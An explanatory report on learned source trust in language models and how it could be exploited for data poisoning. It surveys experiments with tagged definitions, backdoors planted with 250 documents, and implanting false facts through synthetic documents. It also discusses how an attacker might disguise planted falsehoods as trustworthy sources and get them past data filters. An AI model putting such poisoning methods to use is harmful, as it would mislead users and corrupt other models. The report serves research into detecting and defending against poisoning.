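# Learned source trust as a target for data poisoning in language models

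## What does it mean for a language model to trust a source?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a large collection of documents, mostly from the public web, and it can then answer questions about much of what they contain. The collection includes encyclopaedia articles, court records, joke threads and deliberate lies, usually without labels to tell them apart, though many documents carry hints such as a domain name, an institution's name or a sober style. Some evidence suggests that models pick up these hints during training and then learn more from new text that has them. If so, anyone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood has a reason to make the falsehood look as if it came from a reliable source.

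Here, a language model trusts one kind of page more than another if the same sentence changes the model's later answers more when it comes from the first kind. This difference is measurable, and calling it trust implies nothing about attitudes or intentions.

In an invented example, the Karsten Bridge opened in 1913, but someone wants language models to output 1931. They put the sentence "The Karsten Bridge opened in 1931" on two pages. One looks like an encyclopaedia article, with headings, references and a flat tone, and the other is a forum post by an unnamed user. Does a model trained on the first page end up more wrong about the bridge than a model trained on the second?

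### How facts get into a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights, the (often billions of) numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty on each token, which training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. For example, if a year is one token and the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.02 after "The Karsten Bridge opened in", the penalty is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so a page with 1931 on it pushes the model towards 1931, and a page with 1913 pushes it towards 1913. Developers train the model this way first on the whole collection of training text (pretraining) and later,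 more briefly, on chosen text (fine-tuning).

Language models learn facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, because knowing when a bridge opened helps to predict the pages that mention it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this process in small models trained on invented biographies. They tested each person's details in sentences the model had not seen for that person, so that memorising a sentence would not be enough. The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. They then stalled, for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, before they began to link particular details to particular names. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the stall to the time the model needs to form internal circuits for recall, because until then training does not trace an error about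 someone's employer back to that person's name.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo-7B through pretraining and found that the model was more likely to recall a fact correctly if it appeared more often in the training data, regardless of language. Almost any apparent effect of a source could therefore be an effect of repetition. For example, ten forum posts may influence a model more than one article does because they repeat the claim, even if the model gives forums no extra trust.

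How a text affects a model can also depend on the model's earlier training. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave two models identical training on new facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". Before that, one model had seen other facts in five different forms, while the other had seen them only as plain statements. After the identical training, both could complete the plain statement, but when the request was a list entry ("- Capital of X:"), the first model answered 97.7% of the time and the second almost never. Source trust would have to be an effect of this general kind, though the experiment is not evidence for it, because nothing about the source varied. The result also suggests that a test using only one form of question may miss facts the model has learned.

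### Reading a page and having trained on it

The bridge claim can also appear in a model's prompt, the text it receives along with a question. The model's weights then stay the same, and the claim doesn't carry over to the next conversation. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts in its prompt and through fine-tuning. One set of facts described fictional celebrities, always giving the name before the description. When tested on producing the name from the description, the model was nearly perfect with the documents in its prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning on them. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger coherent body of knowledge, but the model still tended to generalise more flexibly from its prompt than from fine-tuning.

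Training gives a liar a different advantage, because the model can come to state a false claim as its own knowledge. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always attributed it to the prompt. On simple questions, only 9% of its answers used the fact as if it were the model's own knowledge. They compared this with synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a model on many generated documents (10,000 per fact in their case) that all assume a chosen claim is true. Models trained this way asserted the claim as something they knew. By "believes" they mean only that a model behaves as if the claim were true, and that sense is enough for everything below.

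Training can make a model treat claims in its prompt more like claims it was trained on. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about ten thousand false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the prompt. On facts that weren't in its training, the 9% rose to 86%, though the model gave up the claims more easily when challenged than the models with a claim trained in.

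The difference that matters most for source trust is that a page in the prompt, masthead included, is still available when the model answers, while a page from training is not. Any effect that a training page's encyclopaedia-like appearance has on how the model treats the bridge claim must therefore either happen during learning or leave a trace in the weights that acts later.

### Three places where the source can count

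Developers favour some sources over others before a model learns from any of them. They filter web text and often include the higher-scoring part several times. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, describes discarding the lowest-scoring 40% of web text within each topic and repeating the best of the rest up to seven times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows the same framework with twenty quality tiers. The scores come from automatic classifiers, which rate how a document reads and cannot check when a bridge opened. An encyclopaedia-like page with the wrong date could therefore enter training seven times while the forum post is left out.

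Suppose both pages pass the filters and each appears once in the training data. During training, the sentence may still affect the model more when it comes from one page than from the other. This possible difference is the main subject of what follows. It is also the least visible of the three, because the developer doesn't set it and the user never sees the page.

The last place is retrieval, where an assistant fetches and reads documents while it answers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting documents with made-up sources. Most favoured government bodies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less favoured source's version could reverse the preference.

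This last kind of influence is easy to mistake for the training kind. Seeding the web with text in the hope that models will repeat it is often called "LLM grooming". *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced in 34.6% of cases, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The study attributes these differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. A citation shows what an assistant retrieved for that answer, so it is poor evidence of what the model learned in training.

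### The vocabulary, applied to the bridge

A *source cue* is any feature of a text that indicates where it comes from, such as a domain name, a tag, an institution's name or a style. The forum post's username and slang are also source cues. A cue is a *reliability signal* if it tends to appear with accurate or useful text in the training data, whatever the source's reputation. If the data contained a careful forum and a sloppy encyclopaedia, the forum's cues would be the reliability signals. The *source weight* of a cue is how strongly a model's beliefs shift when it trains on a text with the cue, compared with the same text without it.

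To *internalise* a text is to treat its content as true when answering later questions. This definition comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, was the first to demonstrate that ordinary training can lead a model to give sources different weight. Its example is the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". A model has internalised this sentence to the extent that it would send a traveller to Rome rather than Paris. For the bridge, a fair test would be to ask the model whether somebody could have driven across it in 1920. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition, and the informal one does not specify which later questions should count.

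The choice of test makes a large difference. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with a thousand for each target. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital between 95.8% and 100% of the time. The same models then answered yes-or-no questions in a guessing game, where a fixed rule chose a city from their answers. In the game, the false capital gained only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over models given matching truthful training. For some other facts, the models answered the direct question correctly, but their answers in the game still shifted the result towards the false city. An experiment that asks only for the bridge's date could therefore overstate the planted page's effect or miss it.

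The remaining terms concern the person behind the pages. *Data poisoning* is placing text in training data in order to change what a model says or does. A *planted claim* is a false statement that an adversary puts where a model will train on it or read it, so the 1931 sentence is a planted claim on both pages. *Mimicry* is giving a planted claim the cues of a reliable source without that source's accuracy, which is what the encyclopaedia-like page does. *Amplification* measures what mimicry buys:

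amplification = effect of the claim with the reliability signal ÷ effect of the claim without it, at the same number of copies

In an invented example, ten forum posts raise the share of wrong answers about the bridge from 2% to 6%, and ten encyclopaedia-like pages raise it from 2% to 8%. The effects are 4 and 6 percentage points, so the amplification is 6/4, or 1.5. An amplification of 1 would mean that the disguise made no difference, and a value below 1 would mean that it reduced the effect. Holding the number of copies fixed excludes the effect of the developer repeating good-looking text.

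When the plain claim has almost no effect, the ratio is noisy, and even a ratio of 1.5 represents a tiny effect. The ratio also doesn't show whether a model would be better off without source weights. A model that discounts forums may keep out more lies from forums than it lets in from text posing as an encyclopaedia. Determining this requires a separate calculation, which depends partly on how many of the lies are disguised as coming from a trusted source.

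### What the adversary can and cannot do

This report assumes an adversary who can publish text but cannot touch the training run. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar attacker, who uses the web as any reader or writer might, does not know which pages a developer will collect, and has no access to the training code, data or weights. The attacker can also try out the filtering tools that developers have made public. In the terms of the US standards institute NIST (2025), such a person has a little "training data control" and some "resource control" (influence over documents that a model fetches at run time), but no "model control".

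Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive used by many developers. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Together, these rates give roughly 0.13% of documents, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents in Dolma 3, a large open training collection. The filters assessed whole pages, and replacing real comments with planted ones made no significant difference to survival, so a planted comment can benefit to some extent from the standing of the page around it.

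It is harder to say how many copies would be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. Ordinary text contains little that would counteract a made-up trigger, but every page that gives 1913 contradicts the claim about 1931, so I would not apply the figure of 250 to false beliefs.

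Some cues are also easier to fake than others. Anyone can write in an encyclopaedic tone, but an attacker usually can't get control of a respected domain name. There are exceptions, because some developers assemble training data from published lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that attackers may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

### A conjecture with two sides

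Krasheninnikov and colleagues raised the risk of poisoning in the impact statement of the paper that first demonstrated the effect. They wrote that teaching models which sources are reliable "could be hugely useful in the fight against misinformation". It might also reduce bias, to the extent that developers can produce unbiased text and train on it as a reliable source. But they thought the risks might outweigh these benefits, because models "might be easily poisoned (intentionally or accidentally) by consistent-seeming support" from prevalent material such as conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings.

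The danger described in the statement comes from agreement among texts, whether or not any of them imitates a trusted source. Thousands of pages can share a misunderstanding without any adversary being involved. The concern about mimicry rests more on a different observation, which Krasheninnikov made in a July 2024 post with the same title as the paper. A model may internalise a text better when the text merely seems useful, because it shares features with text that was useful before, even if it doesn't help predict the rest of the training data. An encyclopaedia-like page about the Karsten Bridge fits that description rather well.

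Both halves of the impact statement were conjecture. The experiments behind it used toy data, with random strings standing in for sources, and none compared the protection with the risk. Krasheninnikov's post still lists the implications for safety among its outstanding questions. Settling the matter would require measuring, in the same model, how much false text is discounted because of learned distrust and how much is accepted because an attacker imitates the cues of a trusted source.

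## Do models learn more from sources that have proved reliable?

It is hard to test how much a language model trusts real sources, because a model trained on the web already associates them with many other things. If it learned more from an encyclopaedia than from a forum, the cause could be the clearer writing, the subject matter, or other pages with the same facts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore made up two sources, each a random string of six characters. Neither string meant anything to the model at the start, so any difference in how it came to treat them had to come from the experimenters' training.

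### Who is xyz?

The experiment used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters (weights), and a set of questions and answers about 4,000 famous people, half of them women. There were six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The experimenters replaced each name with an alias, a random string of five characters. In the paper's illustration, which shortens the aliases to three letters, Cleopatra becomes xyz, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" is "Queen".

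The model could learn who xyz was from a separate document, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call a definition. It consists of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag represents the source. One tag, which I will call reliable, appeared only on definitions that agreed with the answers, and another, which I will call unreliable, appeared only on definitions that contradicted them. For example, an unreliable definition equates abc with Socrates, while the answers describe abc as a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century.

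No training example contained both a definition and a question, so the model could use "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" only by applying it to questions in other training examples. The experimenters also made dates less precise, changing 1812 to "19 century", for example, because an exact birth date could have identified a person without any definition.

In the first stage, the model trained on this material for 20 passes. The material covered 1,000 people with reliable definitions, 1,000 with unreliable ones, 400 with an alias but no definition, and another 400 under their real names. Five of each person's six questions were in the training data, and the sixth was kept for testing. The model did better on the test questions when an alias had a reliable definition than when it had none, as expected, since reliable definitions help to predict the answers. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition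 than with none, so it had partly learned the false definitions even though they could only mislead it.

In the second stage, which was the real test, the model made ten more passes over new definitions, with new people and aliases but no questions this time.

| Alias | Definition | Tag | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | Cleopatra | reliable | yes, and the answers fit Cleopatra |
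| abc | Socrates | unreliable | yes, and the answers fit someone else |
| bgn | Darwin | reliable | none |
| qwe | Curie | unreliable | none |

Nothing in the training data rewarded the model for treating bgn and qwe differently. In the words of Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), "the loss treats all statements identically", where the loss is the penalty that training reduces. The experimenters then asked all six questions about each new alias, counting Darwin's details as correct for bgn and Curie's for qwe. In the paper's illustration, the model answers that bgn was a scientist and qwe was a king. A model that had learned nothing about qwe might well guess "king", because the data contains so much royalty.

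Across 20 runs, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people, the model answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. This difference is a source weight as defined here. It is also implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on the first batch of text changed how much the model learned from the second.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues plot the gap without giving figures, and in their introduction they describe the differences as "small but significant". Results varied little between runs, so there is little doubt that the effect exists in this setting. The gap was wider when the experimenters asked directly for the name behind an alias ("What is the name of bgn?"), although the model got fewer of these questions right overall. The training data contained no questions of this type.

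The model also learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, with essentially the same training loss for the two tags. The difference appeared only when it had to use the content to answer other questions. A developer who checked only how well a model had memorised a planted page could therefore miss the effect of the page's source.

The experiment differs from the Karsten Bridge example, where the false date has to compete with the correct one. Before the second stage, no text connected bgn with anyone, so "bgn is Darwin" had no competition. This is an extreme case of a data void, a topic on which little accurate text exists. It also means the definitions in the second stage were neither true nor false in any ordinary sense, and the result should apply equally to invented claims about subjects that nobody has written about.

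### What makes the gap wider or narrower

Among Pythia models of different sizes, the gap first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected a size effect because the task depends partly on knowledge from pretraining. A model that has not learned where Socrates lived cannot detect that the answers about abc don't fit him. Small models may therefore fail because they lack facts about Socrates, even if they can keep track of sources.

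The gap also depended on batch size, the number of training examples the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The experimenters varied it because gradient alignment, one of their proposed mechanisms, predicts a smaller gap with larger batches. The gap did shrink as batches grew, and it effectively disappeared at about 16,000 examples, nearly the whole dataset. But accuracy also fell across the board, so the larger batches may have damaged learning in general. In a 1-billion-parameter model, there were also hints that the trend reversed at the smallest batch size tested, 32 examples.

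This finding is hard to extrapolate to a commercial training run. Developers use very large batches, but each batch is a tiny fraction of their data. The effect should be weak in pretraining if it depends on the absolute number of examples in a batch, but it could be strong if it depends on the fraction of the data in each batch. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because its largest batch contained both many examples and a large fraction of the data.

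The source effect depended strongly on the order of words within a definition. The standard order was tag, alias, name. The experimenters tried all six orders and found a clear effect only in the two where the name came last. When the alias came after the name, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz", the model did very poorly on the naming questions and showed no source effect on them. This fits the "reversal curse", the same weakness seen when the fine-tuned Gemini model could hardly ever name a celebrity from a description.

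In the order alias, name, tag, the source comes after the claim, like a signature at the bottom of a web page. With this order, the source effect was absent on the naming questions and weak, though statistically clear, on the ordinary ones. This is plausibly because a model like Pythia processes text from left to right, so a tag at the end cannot influence how it processes the name before it. If the same holds for real documents, naming the source in a masthead should matter more than naming it in a footer. The tag didn't have to come first, however, since the order alias, tag, name also produced the effect.

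The effect persisted when the definitions, still preceded by the tag, read more like prose ("According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra"). It was just as strong when the model trained on the material from both stages mixed together. This mixed version is closer to pretraining, where evidence about a source and new claims from that source appear in no particular order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider it the less clean demonstration, because the two sets of documents may affect each other in unknown ways. They also found that the gap widened as the tag more reliably indicated which definitions were correct.

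As a comparison, they put each tagged definition in the prompt, directly before its question. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable tag, even for aliases it had not seen before. The outcome looks similar to that of the two-stage experiment, but the test questions in that experiment contain no tag. The "facts" tag that Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to believe also appears in the prompt, so their result supports the general idea that models can learn what a tag means but does not replicate the two-stage finding.

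### Other models, other data and pictures

Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about films, books and other creative works. They found the effect again, though it seemed smaller on the ordinary questions. They attribute this to the harder material. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the larger models in GPT-Neo, another open family, also showed the effect on the questions about famous people. Only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it on the questions about creative works.

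The evidence from T5-3B is weaker, and I would not put much weight on it either way. This model has a different design, with one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. The result is described as a successful replication in the paper's main text, but the description in the appendix is much more cautious. When the experimenters trained T5 on everything at once, something like the effect seemed to be present while accuracy was falling, and they write that "it is not clear what is actually going on". With two-stage training, the effect appeared for the famous people but seemed to be absent for the creative works.

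A further experiment required no knowledge of history. The researchers trained a model from scratch using Pythia's 70-million-parameter design. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether that number was in a list of eight. For example, if xyz stands for 42, the answer for a list containing 42 is "Yes". The effect was weak but statistically very clear over 50 runs. This model was far smaller than the 1 billion parameters at which the gap appeared for famous people, so the earlier threshold probably had more to do with historical knowledge than with any minimum size for weighing sources.

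In the number task, the model didn't learn to weigh sources when it had plenty of training questions. With 12 questions per alias, the definitions helped and the tags made a difference. With more questions, the model easily reached 99% accuracy on the test questions from the first stage, and the definitions stopped mattering in either stage. Presumably the model could then work out each alias's number from the questions alone. This suggests that a model learns to weigh sources only if their statements contain information it couldn't easily get elsewhere, although one toy task is thin evidence for so general a rule.

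The effect also appeared in an image classifier that had never processed language. Each alias was a grid of handwritten digits, and each digit had a hidden label, A or B. A definition showed the grid with all its labels, and a pattern of black and white squares at the top served as the tag. For each question, the classifier had to label one highlighted digit. When the training data contained at least 50 grids with known labels, the classifier did much better on grids defined with the pattern that had been reliable, and the advantage grew with the number of grids. The tendency therefore doesn't depend on text or on the transformer design that language models share.

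An experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) produced a similar result with a different method and a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The training data described 60 fictitious chatbots, and two made-up publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each one did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included an unsourced description that matched one of the two publications. The researchers varied how often these descriptions matched TechNews, then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

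| Share of unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | How often the model later gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

These numbers suggest a much larger effect than "small but significant", but the test was also easier to pass. The two publications contradicted each other about every chatbot, so even a slight preference for one could decide the answer each time. When a source was right three times out of four, the model gave that source's answer 92% of the time, as one would expect if it usually picks the better source rather than blending the two accounts. The model also only had to recall a description. When the researchers asked it to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable publication had described, their early results were inconclusive.

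*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats both experiments as examples of one ability. On this reading, the model infers that one source is reliable because that would best explain its training data, then applies this conclusion to the source's other statements. This describes what the two results have in common, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training would produce such an inference when nothing rewards it.

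### A bonus for good sources, or a penalty for bad ones?

A gap between the two tags could arise because the first stage teaches the model to learn more than usual from definitions with the reliable tag, or it might only teach the model to learn less than usual from those with the unreliable one. An early version of the paper, *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), could not distinguish these possibilities because its second stage used only the two familiar tags. The 2024 version added definitions tagged with a random string that had not appeared in the first stage.

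On the question "What is the name of bgn?", the model did better for aliases with the unfamiliar tag than for aliases with the reliable one, though it did worse still for aliases with the unreliable tag. A perfect record in the first stage had apparently left the reliable tag less effective than a tag with no record. When the researchers trained the model on both stages together, it did better for aliases with the reliable tag than for those with the unfamiliar one.

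In a hypothetical example, the model names the right person for 20% of aliases with the unreliable tag, 30% with the reliable tag and 35% with the unfamiliar tag. It does 10 percentage points better with the reliable tag than with the unreliable one, but 5 points worse than with the unfamiliar one. The 10-point gap therefore reflects a penalty on the unreliable source rather than added trust in the reliable one. If joint training lowered the result for the unfamiliar tag to 25%, the reliable tag would have a bonus of 5 points and the unreliable tag a penalty of 5.

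Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure how to explain the result. They suggest that the learned preference didn't fully carry over to a type of question that was not in the training data. That may be right, since the first stage trained the model to use reliable definitions for questions about dates and occupations but included no questions that had a name as the answer. Another possible explanation is that an unfamiliar string causes larger adjustments to the model because the model predicts it badly at first, but the paper doesn't test this.

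The two readings imply different strategies for an adversary. If models only penalise bad sources, the encyclopaedia-like page about the Karsten Bridge gains nothing over a page on a fresh website with no recognisable style. Mimicry and being unknown would then both avoid the penalty, and being unknown is probably easier. If models also give a bonus to good sources, imitating an encyclopaedia gives the page influence that a fresh website cannot have. This will also affect measured amplification, because comparing an imitation with a disreputable forum could give a value well above 1 even where comparing it with an unknown site gives 1 or less.

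Joint training seems the better guide to pretraining, because real training data mixes all its sources together, and this favours the idea of a bonus. The two-stage order is closer to what happens when a developer trains a finished model further on newer text. One baseline on one kind of question doesn't settle either case. The experiment also doesn't strictly measure the source weight of either tag, because every definition had a tag, and the unfamiliar string only stands in for a text with no source cue.

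The GPT-3 experiment can't distinguish a preference for one source from a preference against the other, because TechNews and BusinessNews disagreed about every chatbot.

### When useful means repeated

A second line of work began with the question of how much a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen details such as birthdays, universities and employers. Because the details were random, they could calculate how many bits a model must store to reproduce them. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

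They then mixed junk biographies in with the useful ones. One eighth of the training tokens described people who each appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths described 100 million other people, each of whom appeared about once or not at all. The model still saw every useful fact 100 times, but the amount it stored from the useful biographies could fall by a factor of 20. For a model with 100 million parameters, that would mean roughly 5 million bits instead of 100 million.

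Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though nobody told the model what the token meant. The table shows the useful knowledge stored, as a share of what a model stores after seeing each fact 100 times with no junk data.

| Meetings with each useful fact | Junk, no marker | Junk, with marker |
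|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 50% |
| 300 | 33% | about 100% |
| 600 | 67% | not reported |
| 1,000 | 77% | not reported |

Three times as much training made up for the junk when the marker was present, but even ten times as much was not enough without it. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to the domain name "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph. They predict that adding domain names to all training text would considerably increase how much models can store, because models would learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge.

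This resembles source trust, but "useful" here means frequently repeated rather than more accurate. The junk biographies came from the same generator as the useful ones, were no less accurate, and differed only in how often they recurred. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced them with highly repeated junk about only 1,000 people, the model learned the useful knowledge with no loss. The loss came from large numbers of details that never recurred. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also note that a source's usefulness in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment depends on how often its subjects come up, whereas in their own it depends on whether its statements agree with other data.

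The distinction matters for data poisoning because agreement with other text is related to truth, as long as most of the other text is true, but repetition isn't. By the standard of the junk experiment, a website that published the same few falsehoods in a hundred different wordings would count as useful, and a site full of accurate details that each appear only once, such as local court records, would count as junk. I don't know of any test of this prediction, but it follows fairly directly from the experiment's design.

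The experiment also lacks the step that made the two-stage experiment informative. Every biography with the marker appeared at least 100 times, so we can't tell whether an adversary who copied the marker could make the model learn more from a new fact that appeared only once than it would have without the marker.

Allen-Zhu and Li note in a footnote that the remedy also works if the special token goes on the junk instead, so the model only needs some way to tell the two kinds of text apart. When storage is limited, a bonus for good text and a penalty for junk may even amount to the same thing, because any capacity the model doesn't use for junk is available for the rest. The two-stage experiment, with 4,000 people and 2.8 billion parameters, had no comparable shortage, so the two are still different there.

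### On real web text

Developers have since tried Allen-Zhu and Li's suggestion on real data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each web page's domain name before its text and reached the same performance with up to a third less training data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a later study of such labels, describes this result as experimental validation of the suggestion.

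Domain names make training more efficient, but better scores on general benchmarks don't show that the model absorbs more from reliable domains. In one variant, the researchers replaced the domain names with hashes, meaningless codes that are the same for every page of a site, and the benefit was just as large. They conclude that it is enough to show the model which documents belong together. This result is compatible with learned source trust, since random strings also worked as tags in the two-stage experiment. It is equally compatible with a model that uses the codes only to anticipate a page's topic and format and doesn't trust any source more than another.

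Other results suggest that topic accounts for at least part of the gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) separated the domain, which usually indicates format and quality, from the rest of the address, which usually indicates the topic. The domain alone helped, but less than the full address. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also do harm. In its experiments on artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at working out the kind of text from only a short, unlabelled prompt. A model can evidently come to depend on a source cue that users will not supply.

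Explicit source labels have already been used in large-scale training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that uses 11 billion parameters at a time. Each of its training examples began with a line of readable text giving the content type, language, domain and source. In a later phase, the developers stopped training the model to predict these labels because they hypothesized that it had already learned to use them. Their aim was efficiency, but a model trained this way has a clear, consistent source cue on every document, much like the tags in the two-stage experiment, so it would be a good place to look for source weights.

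As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the two-stage result on realistic pretraining data, although Krasheninnikov and colleagues called this an important next step in 2024. A direct test could be simple. Researchers could take a model trained with domain labels, train it further on new claims about obscure subjects with randomly assigned labels, and compare its later answers across labels. The labels should include an unknown domain, so that researchers can distinguish a bonus for reliable domains from a penalty for unreliable ones.

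The closest realistic evidence so far is evidence against the idea that models learn more from reliable sources. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used synthetic document finetuning to implant false facts and varied how credible the documents' sources looked, for example by adding well-known institutions or removing every affiliation. Apparent credibility had little effect on learning, and it mattered more whether the documents were consistent and stated the false fact directly. This is a good reason not to read too much into results from random strings and aliases. But a large set of documents that all support one claim may leave little for a good source to add, so the result is weaker evidence about claims that appear only once or twice.

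## Why would ordinary training make a model weigh sources?

In the experiment with random tags, the model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss three possible explanations but say their work's main limitation is that they have no conclusive one. A fourth explanation, from research on how models tell true statements from false ones, is based on the kinds of author who wrote the training text. More than one explanation could be right. They matter for poisoning because they differ on what someone imitating a reliable source would have to copy and whether the source cue must still be present when somebody asks the question.

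### Gradient alignment

The gradient of a text is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, which gives how fast the penalty on that text would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the model takes a small training step on a definition, the penalty on a question changes by roughly

−(step size) × (length of the definition's gradient) × (length of the question's gradient) × (cosine similarity of the two)

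Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training on "qwerty bgn Darwin" therefore improves the answer to "What did bgn do?" to the extent that their gradients align.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that after the first stage, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag align better with those of their questions than the gradients of definitions with the unreliable tag do. Reliable definitions agree with the answers, so aligning the two does less harm to the model's predictions. They expect some alignment because Smith and colleagues (2021) found that training in small batches favours parameter settings where the gradients of different examples vary little.

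To test this, they took the model after the first stage and computed gradients for the definitions reserved for the second:

alignment = average over aliases of [average over the alias's questions of cos(definition's gradient, question's gradient)]

The result was already higher for definitions with the reliable tag before the model had trained on any of these definitions or learned anything about bgn or qwe.

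Another measure, the squared distance between the gradients of definitions and questions, gave a different result. It was about the same for both tags, or possibly larger for the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attributed this to gradients being longer for the reliable tag. For example, two gradients of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.1 have a squared distance of 1.8, while two of length 2 with a similarity of 0.3 have a squared distance of 5.6, despite being better aligned. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the theory well, because the small-batch result concerns variance, which depends on squared distances.

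The weaker source effect with larger batches, which the theory predicts, is only modest support, because overall accuracy fell too.

A more basic difficulty is that, for small training steps, the formula above makes alignment almost another description of the effect. If one definition improves later answers more than another does, its gradient must align more with the gradients of the questions, whatever the cause. Measuring alignment therefore helps show when the difference arises, but not what produced it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think alignment is part of the mechanism, but don't know what leads to it.

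### Selective retrieval from the weights

The second proposal is that the model learns which stored definitions to retrieve. It would store definitions with the two tags slightly differently because the tags are different strings. In the first stage, using reliable definitions would improve its answers and using unreliable ones wouldn't, so it would learn to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. In the second stage, it would store the definition of bgn like the earlier reliable definitions, and so retrieve it when asked about bgn. This is compatible with gradient alignment, which concerns why training would produce a source effect, not how the parameters would implement it.

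If the model uses a definition's tag while answering a question, information about the tag should be present in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this information with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. The probes used the activations from a question about an alias to predict which tag its definition had carried. They were tested on aliases not used to train them, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

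| Order of words in the definition | Source effect | Probe recovers the tag |
|---|---|---|
| tag, alias, name | yes | no |
| alias, tag, name | yes | yes |

The likely reason for the difference is the reversal curse. Ordinary training teaches the model to predict the tag from the alias when the tag comes straight after it. If the tag comes first, the model would have to recall the tag from the alias after seeing them in the opposite order. With that order, the probe couldn't even detect whether an alias had ever had a definition.

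The source effect appears in both cases, so it doesn't seem to depend on a recoverable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that, when answering, the model is unlikely to be working out which tag a definition had. In the first stage, the tag perfectly indicated whether the definition was correct, so the model is probably not working out whether the definition was correct either.

A failed linear probe is only modest evidence that the information is absent, because the model might hold it in a form the probe can't find. A later experiment makes that evidence slightly stronger. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on aliases for 16,000 famous people in six successive stages. Linear probes distinguished aliases from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, so such probes can recover some facts about how a model learned an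 alias. However, these probes had more aliases to learn from than the tag probes had.

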